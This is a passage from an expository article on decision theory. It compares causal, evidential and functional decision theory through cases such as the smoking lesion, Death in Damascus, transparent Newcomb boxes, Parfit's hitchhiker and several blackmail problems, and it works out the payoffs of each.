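Let p be her probability that she has the lesion, and let q be her probability that the function without the lesion would return "smoke". Suppose that she is in fact running the function of someone who likes smoking. She sets the output of that function to each option in turn, and values the results by the preferences it contains:

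- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The $10,000 is the value of a 1% chance of escaping cancer if she has the lesion, and the $990,000 is the value of a 99% chance if she doesn't. Neither p nor q changes between the two lines, so smoking is better by p × $1,000. If p is 0.5 and q is 0, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining is worth $500,000. The advantage is less than $1,000 because, if she lacks the lesion, the other function controls what she does and this output has no effect.

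Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the smoking lesion problem is "badly confused". They agree that it is unrealistic because it requires people to choose without knowing their own desires. They also consider it unfair to Eve. If everyone around her follows EDT, none of them smoke, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion and her beliefs are false. Her beliefs can be true only if the people around her decide in some other way and she doesn't know it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the problem only because of its place in the history of the subject, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it.

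Sjölander's equations lead to a similar difficulty for CDT. If everyone followed either EDT or CDT, each person's act would depend only on the theory she follows and her beliefs. So if the lesion affects who smokes, either it does so by changing people's theory or beliefs, or some people follow neither theory.

### The tickle defence

The reply that an agent already learns the bad news from her urge to smoke is called the tickle defence. The philosopher Ellery Eells based it on the claim that a common cause such as the lesion can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an agent feels a tickle in his little finger exactly when the predictor has put the million in the box.

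Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in probabilities. Let C be the presence of the common cause, A the act of smoking, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. If C influences the act only through these, it makes no difference once T is given:

P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

An agent who knows her own mind is certain of T, so for her this becomes P(A | C) = P(A | not C). Independence is symmetric, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A). Her smoking is therefore no longer evidence of the lesion, and EDT permits her to smoke. The defence also favours taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it makes EDT agree with CDT but not with FDT.

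Neal wonders whether the tickle defence is "too clever", and suspects that people approve of smoking in this case because they think about causes and look for an evidential justification afterwards. He also agrees with Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, that an agent who can feel the tickle is not in a real smoking lesion problem.

Neal therefore changes the case so that the lesion influences how people decide rather than what they want. In his story, everybody wants to smoke, though much less than they want to avoid cancer, and everybody knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. When interviewed, smokers and non-smokers show no difference in beliefs or desires. So the lesion must make people more likely to use a decision rule such as CDT. Eells had dismissed this possibility, arguing that rational people all use the correct rule. Neal answers that the dispute over Newcomb's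 problem shows how many people make mistakes about decision theory and persist in them for decades.

In this version, Neal thinks EDT seems to recommend abstaining, and he would smoke. Fiona would smoke too if the cancer still doesn't depend on what her function returns. But the revised case has a weakness like the original's. If Eve knows which rule she follows, she already knows how likely she is to have the lesion, and she learns nothing more about it from her act. The case therefore tests EDT only with people who don't know how they decide until they have acted.

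The defence also needs to explain how an agent gets to know her own mind so well. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger offers an explanation in which the agent keeps revising her beliefs as she deliberates. He argues that this process can remove the correlation between her act and the state of the world. Khan agrees that this leads the evidential theorist to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. But the model gives no settled answer in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose between staying and fleeing, and Death has probably foreseen where she will be. Khan concludes that reconciling the two theories in that case would require further, questionable assumptions.

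Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to criticise EDT with other cases, including one about a cosmic ray. An agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and she will then have to pay $1,000 for a medical check. Suppose Eve expects to take the $1. She then believes that she would take the $100 only if a ray had struck her, which would leave her $900 worse off. So she takes the $1, as she expected to. Carl and Fiona both ignore the correlation and take the $100. The example requires Eve to start with a strange expectation about herself, but not to be ignorant of her desires.

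### When the three rules agree

The formulas also show why the three theories agree about most everyday decisions, in which the agent's act causes everything that correlates with it. (The act itself may still depend on the output of her own function.) In such cases

E(V | ACT = a) = E(V | do(ACT = a)) = E(V | do(FDT(P, G) = a)),

where x is missing because the agent has observed nothing relevant. If the act brings about everything it is correlated with, then learning of the act and intervening on it lead to the same expectations. Setting the output adds nothing either, because the output affects the world only through the act.

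### Choosing a rule and using logical causes

FDT departs from CDT in two ways at once, and it is useful to see what each contributes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate them by adding a second layer to the graph. Each ordinary variable gets a "mechanism" variable that fixes how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, which here is the same thing as her policy. If D is the decision and D̃ is the rule, CDT evaluates do(D = d) given what the agent has observed. FDT evaluates do(D̃ = d̃) and does not condition on the observation. (This simplifies the original formula, in which Fiona sets only her function's output for her current observation.)

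The other departure concerns what the arrows mean. MacDermott and colleagues illustrate it with two players in a prisoner's dilemma who have identical source code. One can imagine altering the compiled program inside one player, which leaves the other player as she was. Or one can imagine that the source code compiles differently wherever it exists, which changes both. The first is a physical intervention and the second is a logical one. Combining the two distinctions gives four theories:

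| | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| CDT (chooses an act, physical causes) | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT (chooses a rule, physical causes) | One box | Defect |
| Updateful FDT (chooses an act, logical causes) | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT (chooses a rule, logical causes) | One box | Cooperate |

In this framework, an agent can take one box without appealing to logical causes if she chooses a rule and the prediction physically depends on it. Cooperating with the twin does require logical causes, because neither player's rule physically affects the other's. A causal decision theorist may well object to the second row because the predictor examined the agent's rule before she began to deliberate, so changing the rule now would not affect the prediction.

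Sjölander calculates how much the prediction would have to depend on the agent's decision theory for EDT to win more than CDT. He imagines a policymaker who could get a whole population to follow one theory, and compares the average winnings. Let Δ be the increase in the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, CDT does better only when Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, this threshold is 0.001. A predictor who used only age, sex and education would not respond to the change of theory, so Δ would be zero and CDT would win more on average.

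MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the model that each theory requires. For EDT, she can watch similar agents face the same problem and record their acts and payoffs. For CDT, she would need an experiment that randomly assigns acts to similar agents in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. For FDT, she needs to know what would happen if a function had a different output everywhere it is computed, and MacDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet say how she could find this out, even in principle. They call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and think solving it would take something like a formal theory of logical causation.

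In the meantime, they suggest an updateless version of EDT as a substitute. It would condition on the agent's decision rule, so it would need only observed correlations. It would still take one box and cooperate with the twin. As far as they can tell, it differs from FDT only in problems that philosophers regard as questionably defined, such as the smoking lesion.

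## What is held fixed when one option dominates another

However one calculates the expected value of taking one box, a causal decision theorist can still object that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because taking both pays $1,000 more whatever box B contains.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that we must decide what else changes when the agent switches options before we can say which option dominates. They compare changing the act while holding the prediction fixed to watching a working calculator add 6288 and 1048, then imagining that it displays 3159 even though the sum is still 7336.

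The table shows what the agent gains or loses in Newcomb's problem by taking both boxes instead of one, depending on what she holds fixed.

| Held fixed | Result of taking both boxes instead of one |
|---|---|
| Box B is full | $1,000 more |
| Box B is empty | $1,000 more |
| The prediction matches her choice | $999,000 less |
| The prediction does not match her choice | $1,001,000 more |

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates if the agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed. If she instead holds fixed whether the prediction matches her choice, neither option dominates, and she has to weigh the two cases by their probabilities. But with a perfect predictor a mismatch is impossible, so taking only the opaque box dominates.

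Yudkowsky and Soares define dominance for FDT as follows: one output dominates another if switching to it is sometimes better and never worse, holding constant all the relevant subjunctive dependencies. They also define a version for EDT, in which one act dominates another if its conditional expected value is higher, so refraining "dominates" smoking in the smoking lesion problem. This stretches the word, because dominance normally compares options case by case without using probabilities, whereas the EDT version just restates EDT's ordinary rule.

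None of this refutes the causal argument. In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu quotes a statement of the dominance principle by Joyce that applies only to events causally independent of the agent's options. Causal theorists therefore state what they hold fixed, and they hold it fixed because the agent can no longer affect the box's contents. But the argument gives CDT no independent support, because someone who doubts that causal independence is the right condition will doubt the dominance principle on the same grounds.

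Ordinary English seems to favour the causal side. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz supposes that box B is actually empty and asks what would happen if the agent took only that box. The natural answer is that she would get an empty box. He allows that if the predictor is highly reliable, the question can also be read in a way that makes the answer a million, because the predictor would have foreseen her choice. But the first reading is still available, and it stands out more when the predictor is less reliable.

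Yudkowsky and Soares would rather judge theories by how much utility their followers achieve. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that the result depends on whether one compares agents who face the same choice or also counts how their dispositions affect which choices they face. So this test isn't neutral either. Critics of CDT have therefore looked for cases where its advice seems wrong even to people who would take both boxes.

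### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper introduced decision theorists to the story of a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo.

In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, Death's appointment book relies on perfect predictions of where people will be. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and she dies if she and Death are in the same city tomorrow. Survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing costs $1,000. Counting death in Damascus as zero, the payoffs are:

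| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

Fiona, who follows FDT, holds fixed that Death will be wherever she is. She compares dying in Damascus without losing any money to dying in Aleppo and losing $1,000, so she stays in Damascus, as an evidential decision theorist would.

Carl, who follows CDT, holds Death's location fixed, and neither option dominates. Let d be his probability that Death is in Damascus:

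- Stay: (1 − d) × $1,000,000.
- Flee: d × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

Since Death will be wherever Carl is, d is also Carl's probability that he will stay. Gibbard and Harper point out that whether he expects to stay or to flee, the other option looks better.

Joyce proposed a way for Carl to stop going back and forth, using a model of deliberation developed by Brian Skyrms. *Cheating Death in Damascus* illustrates it with an agent who begins 90% sure that he will stay. With the payoffs above, staying is then worth $100,000 to Carl and fleeing $899,000. He shouldn't set off yet, because this result is new evidence about what he will do. He knows that he tends to do what looks best, so he should now think it more likely that he will flee, and therefore more likely that Death is in Aleppo. He adjusts his probabilities and calculates again, each time becoming more confident, but not certain, that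 he will take the option that looks better. The process ends at d = 0.5005, when Carl is 50.05% confident that he will stay and calculates that each option is worth $499,500.

Philosophers call a choice ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who knows that she will make it. Neither staying nor fleeing is ratifiable here, but Carl's divided state of mind is stable. Levinstein and Soares report that Joyce permits someone in that state to go to either city, while Frank Arntzenius, who has a similar account, thinks CDT settles only what Carl should believe. Levinstein and Soares assume that Carl tosses a mental coin weighted to match his probabilities. One of their reasons, given in the 2017 version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, is that people who often face such choices and are 50.05% confident of staying should stay about 50.05% of the time. The coin seems random to Carl, but Death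 can predict it. Carl therefore flees almost half the time, and when he does, he dies in Aleppo having wasted $1,000.

### A coin that Death cannot predict

Carl wastes only about $500 on average, and whichever city he dies in, he can say that he would have lived if he had gone to the other. But Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper *Dicing with Death* added an offer that makes Carl's position look much worse. The agent can buy a truly random coin and let it decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land, so buying it gives her a 50% chance of survival. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, the coin costs $1.

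Fiona works out that buying the coin is worth $499,499, which is $500,000 for the chance of survival, minus $500 for the 50% chance that she has to travel, minus the $1 price. Without the coin, she can do no better than $0, so she buys it.

Carl also values the coin at $499,499. But he thinks that he already has an option worth at least $499,500. In his calculation, the values of staying and fleeing always average $499,500, whatever d is, so the better of them can't be worth less than that. He therefore keeps his dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares have him explain that he would "rather take my chances with certain death". (They put the value of randomising at $500,500, which corresponds to counting staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of fleeing as a loss. The choice of baseline makes no difference to the argument.)

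Carl and Fiona agree about what the coin is worth but disagree about the value of not buying it. Carl knows that he will die if he doesn't buy it. His calculation leaves this out because it treats Death's location as independent of where he goes.

Schwarz, who defends CDT, replied to Ahmed in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He points out that if a causal theorist ends up undecided, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, and that the result depends on whether Death can predict it. If survival is worth 10 and travel is free, the average payoffs seem to be:

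| What Death can predict | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the tie-break nor the coin | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in two of the four cases and worse in one, but that one is the case Ahmed had in mind. Schwarz argues that even there CDT doesn't recommend staying undecided. An agent who knows that Death can foresee the tie-break knows that indecision will kill her, and every definite option looks better than that. But none of the definite options is stable either, so CDT permits nothing. Schwarz finds this "a little awkward". He suggests that decision theory might give no recommendation in such cases, or that causal theorists might add a rule for choosing among unstable options. Deciding to toss the coin would then come out best, so a causal theorist who accepts the rule can buy the coin,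 though the rule isn't part of standard CDT.

Lu questions whether the case makes sense. If a causal theorist's final choice seems random even to her, it is hard to see how Death could predict it. A perfect simulation of her reasoning would reach the same divided state without settling on a choice. But a copy of her whole brain might well break the tie the same way she does, if the tie-breaking process is deterministic.

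Lu also argues that people confuse the case with a different one. A footballer facing a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties has a gadget that will randomise the direction of the kick but leave a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, the kicker should obviously use the gadget. But if the goalkeeper commits to a side when the kicker walks onto the pitch, closes his eyes, and still saves 99%, Lu thinks the gadget would only leave a scar. Kickers who used it would still score half their penalties, compared with one in a hundred for those who didn't. Someone who would take one box in Newcomb's problem will probably want the gadget in both cases.

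### A dominated climb

Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that some version of CDT might recommend buying the coin, so they devised another case, Death on Olympus, intended as a counterexample to every standard version. Death has again predicted where the agent will be. She can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. This time, life is worth $1,000 to her, and talking with the gods, which she gets to do if she dies on Olympus, is worth $1,501.

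| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Wherever Death is, climbing is worse than either alternative, so a causal theorist never climbs, however she handles instability. She dies in one of the cities with nothing. Fiona compares only the outcomes in which Death is where she is, so she climbs and gets $500.

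This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, though Levinstein and Soares consider it a clearer counterexample, and many readers will agree. A committed two-boxer can say that a climber who meets Death on Olympus would have survived in Damascus, and so passed up $500.

An evidential theorist would climb too, so the case doesn't favour FDT over EDT. To argue for FDT over EDT, Levinstein and Soares use XOR Blackmail, a case devised by Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends her a letter asking for $1,000. He explains in it that he sent it because either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An evidential theorist pays, because paying would show that she has no termites. The tickle defence doesn't help,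 since she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. Causal and functional theorists refuse. Fiona thinks that paying might have changed whether she got the letter, but not whether she has termites. Whether she has them or not, paying leaves her $1,000 worse off, so refusing dominates.

Fiona therefore has to know which facts depend on her output, and this isn't always obvious. In Andy Egan's Psychopath Button, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like to be rid of them, but she is confident that only a psychopath would press it, and she would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath is a matter of how one would act in various situations, so whether she is one depends on her algorithm. On this reading, she shouldn't press the button. They acknowledge that one could also treat psychopathy as bypassing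 her reasoning and affecting her actions directly, which calls for a different graph.

### Taking money from causal decision theorists

Handing over money that one could have kept is more embarrassing than losing out to a predictor. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are 75% accurate. The buyer cannot randomise in a way that she can't predict.

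Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing $3, so it is worth $0.75 and he loses $0.25 on average. But a causal theorist calculates with the probabilities he had before choosing. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at most one is empty, and at least one must have at least a 50% chance of containing $3. He values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it.

The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right 60% of the time, she can put $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will value at least one of them at $1.125 or more, but the box he buys will be worth only $0.90 on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million, so people are evidently predictable enough for the seller to profit.

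The seller can turn the average loss into a certain one with another offer on Monday, after she has made her prediction and the day before she is due to sell the boxes. For $0.20, she will cancel Tuesday's sale. A causal theorist knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have kept his money by refusing both offers. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

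A causal theorist might reply that people often want to bind their future selves. CDT recommends committing to one box before Newcomb's predictor makes the prediction but taking both afterwards, and EDT leads to a similar reversal when the boxes are transparent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the change is justified in those cases because, between the two decisions, the agent loses her influence over the box or sees what is in it, whereas nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

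Randomising only partly solves the problem. A buyer who chooses between the boxes by tossing an unpredictable coin makes money on average. But if the seller can see him toss it and empties the boxes when he does, tossing it causes him to lose money, so a causal theorist goes back to choosing for himself. He could instead follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday. He would then refuse to pay the $0.20, but following the plan doesn't help if his only decision is which box to buy.

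Oesterheld and Conitzer call the original offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they also describe a modification of CDT that would avoid it. The buyer could consider several sets of probabilities, including one on which the first box is probably empty and one on which the second is, and judge each option by the set that makes it look worst. He would then buy nothing, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This is possible because buying nothing isn't a dominated option if he can't randomise, since a buyer whose box turns out to be empty loses a dollar. The case therefore challenges how causal theorists assign probabilities rather than causal dominance itself. It also doesn't favour FDT in particular, because evidential theorists would buy nothing too.

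Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the version of CDT that loses the money. He thinks an option must look best by the agent's probabilities at the moment of choice, not by those the agent had before deliberating. A buyer who is about to take a box expects it to be empty, so he can't rationally take it. He can't rationally refuse both boxes either, since one of them would then look worth more than its price. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, he should stay undecided and will profit on average. If she can, no option is stable. Schwarz thinks that either buying nothing is then intuitively better than buying a box, or rationality permits and forbids nothing. Either way, he denies that CDT permits the sequence of choices that guarantees a loss, so the buyer avoids the charge of irrationality. But unless the buyer accepts the intuitive ranking, he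 gets no advice about whether to keep his dollar.

Other causal theorists appeal to risk aversion. Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that it can explain their proper response to a similar case called The Frustrater. He concedes that this explanation doesn't cover Ahmed's coin and regards the right causal response to pure instability as an open problem.

Schwarz is more puzzled by a case from Dmitri Gallow, in which causal dominance does lead to a loss. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C. She may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box it expects her to end up with, $100 in the next box, and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose she has taken A. If the predictor expects her to keep it, A is worth nothing and B is worth $100. If it expects her to swap, A is worth −$100 and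 B is worth nothing. In both cases B is worth $100 more than A, so swapping leaves her $40 better off than keeping A, after the fee. Yet when the predictor is right, agents who swap lose $60 and agents who keep their box break even.

Schwarz answers as two-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. The predictor puts the debt in the box of an agent it expects to swap, so causal theorists start with a worse box and gain by swapping. A one-boxer will reply that causal theorists have the worse box only because the predictor foresaw that they would swap.

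## Choosing after the outcome is already visible

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can't see what is in the opaque box when she chooses. Gary Drescher's version makes both boxes transparent. The predictor, which is again right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent will leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. The agent walks in and sees that both boxes are full.

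Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Eve, who follows EDT, does the same, since she can already see the million and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the usual view is that one should take both boxes. Fiona, who follows FDT, takes only box B, even though she knows that the million is there and won't vanish if she takes the thousand as well.

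### How Fiona uses an observation

When Carl or Eve sees a full box, each discards every possibility in which the box is empty and chooses among the rest. Fiona keeps those possibilities. What she sees is an input to her decision function, so the function has separate outputs for a full box and an empty one, and her graph has a node for each. When she sees a full box, she sets the node for the full-box output. The prediction depends on that node, and the prediction determines what she will see and therefore which of the two outputs her body will carry out.

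To compare her options, she also needs q, the probability that she takes both boxes if she sees that box B is empty.

- Suppose her output on seeing a full box is "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor foresees this and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it makes a mistake and leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000 if she then takes both. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
- Suppose her output on seeing a full box is "both boxes". With probability 0.99 the predictor leaves box B empty, and she gets $1,000 if she then takes both. With probability 0.01 it fills the box by mistake and she gets $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + $990q.

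One box wins by at least $979,010, whatever q is. (Yudkowsky and Soares print the second total as "$110,00 + q · $990", which is a slip. They also write the expected value as if Fiona conditioned on seeing a full box, but their sums include the cases in which she sees an empty one.)

Fiona sees that the box is full and considers taking both boxes. She reasons that if her deliberation ended in that choice, the predictor would probably have foreseen it, and she would be looking at an empty box instead.

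Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. Transparent boxes allow four:

| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty. The predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so she loses nothing by taking the thousand dollars when B is empty. Both versions of FDT recommend this policy, and as far as Yudkowsky and Soares can tell, the two versions differ only in some problems with several agents.

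These values are *updateless*, meaning that they are calculated from the probabilities the agent had before she looked. Soares and Fallenstein give a general reason for choosing policies this way. An agent who chooses among policies can always pick the one that responds to each observation as an updating agent would, but she can also pick others, so she never does worse when judged in advance. Someone already facing a full box may reply that she no longer cares how the policy looked in advance.

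### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people have the opposite intuition about a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000. If the agent reaches the city, should she pay?

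Once they are in the city, Carl and Eve have nothing more to gain from the driver, so neither would pay. If they are clever enough to foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them to die. Fiona would pay, so she can promise sincerely, and the driver will very probably drive her to the city.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the transparent Newcomb problem again. With their figures the match is exact, assuming that an agent who sees an empty box B takes the thousand:

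| Hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Sees B full and takes one | $1,000,000 |
| Reaches the city and doesn't pay | $0 | Sees B full and takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Dies in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Sees B empty and takes both | $1,000 |

Each payoff on the right is $1,001,000 more than the one on the left. If the driver misjudges 1% of the people who would pay and 1% of those who wouldn't, someone who would pay loses $10,990 on average and someone who wouldn't loses $990,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as between the corresponding policies for the boxes.

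Some philosophers pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the description of the boxes draws attention to a pile of money, while the hitchhiker's story draws attention to death. They also note that by not paying, the hitchhiker would betray someone who saved her life. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to wording deserve little trust.

But the moral difference may explain the intuition in a way that doesn't help FDT. For someone who cares about keeping her word, breaking it can be worse than losing $1,000, so she would pay even if she followed CDT. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly suggests that an agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate, and that a proud agent may prefer ruin to giving in to a blackmailer. He would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care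 about other people.

A commenter on Schwarz's post removed the rescue and the large prize. In the version that Schwarz worked out from the comment, Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She can't make him return it. She convinces him that on Monday she worked out that FDT would recommend returning the $9, and that this amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. According to FDT, Fred should hand over the $9, because he then ends up with $11 instead of $10. Yet the $20 is already in his wallet, and few people would feel inclined to give $9 back. The commenter thought that one-boxing sounds right in Newcomb's problem partly because it resembles stories in which greed is punished.

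### Precommitment and the value of information

Since intuitions about these cases conflict, Yudkowsky and Soares offer more general arguments. One starts from the fact that Carl and Eve would both bind themselves to take only one box if they knew about the transparent boxes in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if making this commitment is rational, so is acting predictably as if one had made it. Real commitments take foresight and often money, but Fiona gets the same benefit without making one.

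A causal decision theorist can accept the premise but reject the conclusion, as she does when box B is opaque, because only the early commitment affects the prediction. If she had bound herself, she would have no decision left to make when she saw the boxes.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether a theory of rational choice should endorse its own use. Soares and Fallenstein show that CDT does not always do so. Suppose an agent will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. CDT recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, but not after, even though its preferences stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rationality if it recommends that its followers stop using it as soon as they can. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that a rational agent can be inconsistent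 over time in this way.

One could also try to make all the useful commitments at once, as *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* invites its readers to do. It treats refusing blackmail and paying Parfit's driver as results of a single "generalized precommitment". A causal theorist who can really bind herself this way has reason to do so, but only to influence predictions that nobody has made yet.

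Yudkowsky and Soares's other argument is about information. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something, since she can always ignore it. But Eve expects to be worse off if she sees what is in box B. If she could blindfold herself before the predictor made its forecast, she would face the ordinary Newcomb's problem, take one box and get $990,000 on average. If she looks, she takes both boxes and averages $11,000. A blindfold is therefore worth up to $979,000 to her. Fiona takes only box B whether or not she can see into it, so she has no use for a blindfold.

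This counts against EDT more than CDT, since Carl takes both boxes with or without the blindfold. It is also less damaging than it sounds, because the economists' principle holds when only the agent's knowledge changes. Here the predictor also responds to what the agent would do with the information, and in dealings with other people it is quite normal to be better off not knowing something or not being able to act on it.

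### Refusing a blackmailer

A threat has the same structure, except that the agent wants the predictor to leave her alone. In Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail case, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and the agent. She has written a program that, once started, will publish the information unless the agent sends the blackmailer $1,000 within 24 hours. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000, and the blackmailer can't stop the program once it is running. She doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are perfect. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts.

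Eve and Carl would pay $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows this, so she starts the program. Both would have paid beforehand for a way to commit to refusing. Fiona considers what her function returns on receiving the letter. If it returns "pay", the letter comes and Fiona loses $1,000, but if it returns "refuse", the letter never comes and she loses nothing. She would therefore refuse, so the blackmailer leaves her alone.

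If the blackmailer can make mistakes, Fiona has to weigh the risk. Suppose the blackmailer always starts the program against someone who would pay, and starts it with probability e against someone who would refuse.

- Pay: the expected loss is $1,000.
- Refuse: the expected loss is e × $1,000,000.

Refusing is better if e is below 0.1%. At 0.09% it costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses. At 0.11% it costs $1,100, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% for the case in which she pays, but refusing would then cost only $110.)

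The threshold is the demand divided by the threatened loss, so it can be much higher. In Soares and Fallenstein's earlier version of this case, a researcher demands $100 million from a stock-trading AI and threatens it with a computer virus that would cost it at least $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein assume perfect prediction, but if the loss were exactly $150 million, refusing would be better even if the researcher mistakenly released the virus against 60% of the agents that would refuse.

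Fiona therefore has no general rule against giving in to threats. She pays if the blackmailer would have made the threat regardless of how she responds to threats. But if e is 0.09% and the letter arrives, she refuses and loses $1,000,000, even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that paying $1,000 would prevent the loss.

### What each departure from CDT contributes

Fiona's two departures from CDT, setting a logical output and not updating, matter in different cases.

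Suppose she set the output of her function but then discarded every possibility that her observation ruled out. Her choices with her twin and the opaque box would stay the same, because she observes nothing relevant there. But she would take both transparent boxes, keep the driver's $1,000 and pay the blackmailer. In each of these three cases, the benefit of doing otherwise lies in a possibility she would have discarded.

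Suppose she chose a policy in advance but counted only its physical effects. She would defect against her twin, but she would refuse ordinary blackmail as long as her choice of policy could still influence the blackmailer's forecast. Soares and Fallenstein constructed a case, retro blackmail, in which it can't. The researcher first obtains the AI's original source code. Then, before he decides whether to release the virus, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. He knows about this chance and tries to predict from the old code how the AI will use it.

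A causal reasoner turns down the chance to rewrite itself. It thinks the researcher's forecast depends on what its old code would do, which it can no longer affect. If the old code would lead to a rewrite, the researcher won't threaten the agent, whatever it does now. If not, the threat will come, and the agent will need to be able to pay. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that such an agent might even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. An updateless version of CDT also pays the researcher. An agent that treats its decision and the forecast as results of the same algorithm accepts the rewrite, and the researcher leaves it alone. Choosing policies is therefore not enough in this case, and the agent must also reason about the logical output of its algorithm.

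### XOR Blackmail

In XOR Blackmail, the case of the termite letter, it is Eve who goes wrong, and Carl and Fiona agree. If the predictor is perfect, there are four possible results:

| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| An agent who would pay | Gets the letter, loses $1,000 | No letter, loses $1,000,000 |
| An agent who would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Gets the letter, loses $1,000,000 |

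Eve pays because paying would be good news, but her willingness to pay doesn't make termites any less likely. If p is the probability of termites, this willingness costs her an extra (1 − p) × $1,000 on average. In the original version, by Soares and Fallenstein, the bad news is a company scandal that has a 0.4% chance of being real and would cost the agent $150 million, and the letter's sender asks for $100 million. An agent who would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one who would refuse.

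Carl and Fiona refuse to pay for different reasons. To show the difference, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that each has termites and has received the letter, and ask what would have happened if Carl and Fiona had paid. Carl answers that he would still have received the letter and would have lost another $1,000, so a perfect predictor would have been wrong. Fiona answers that the predictor would not have sent the letter.

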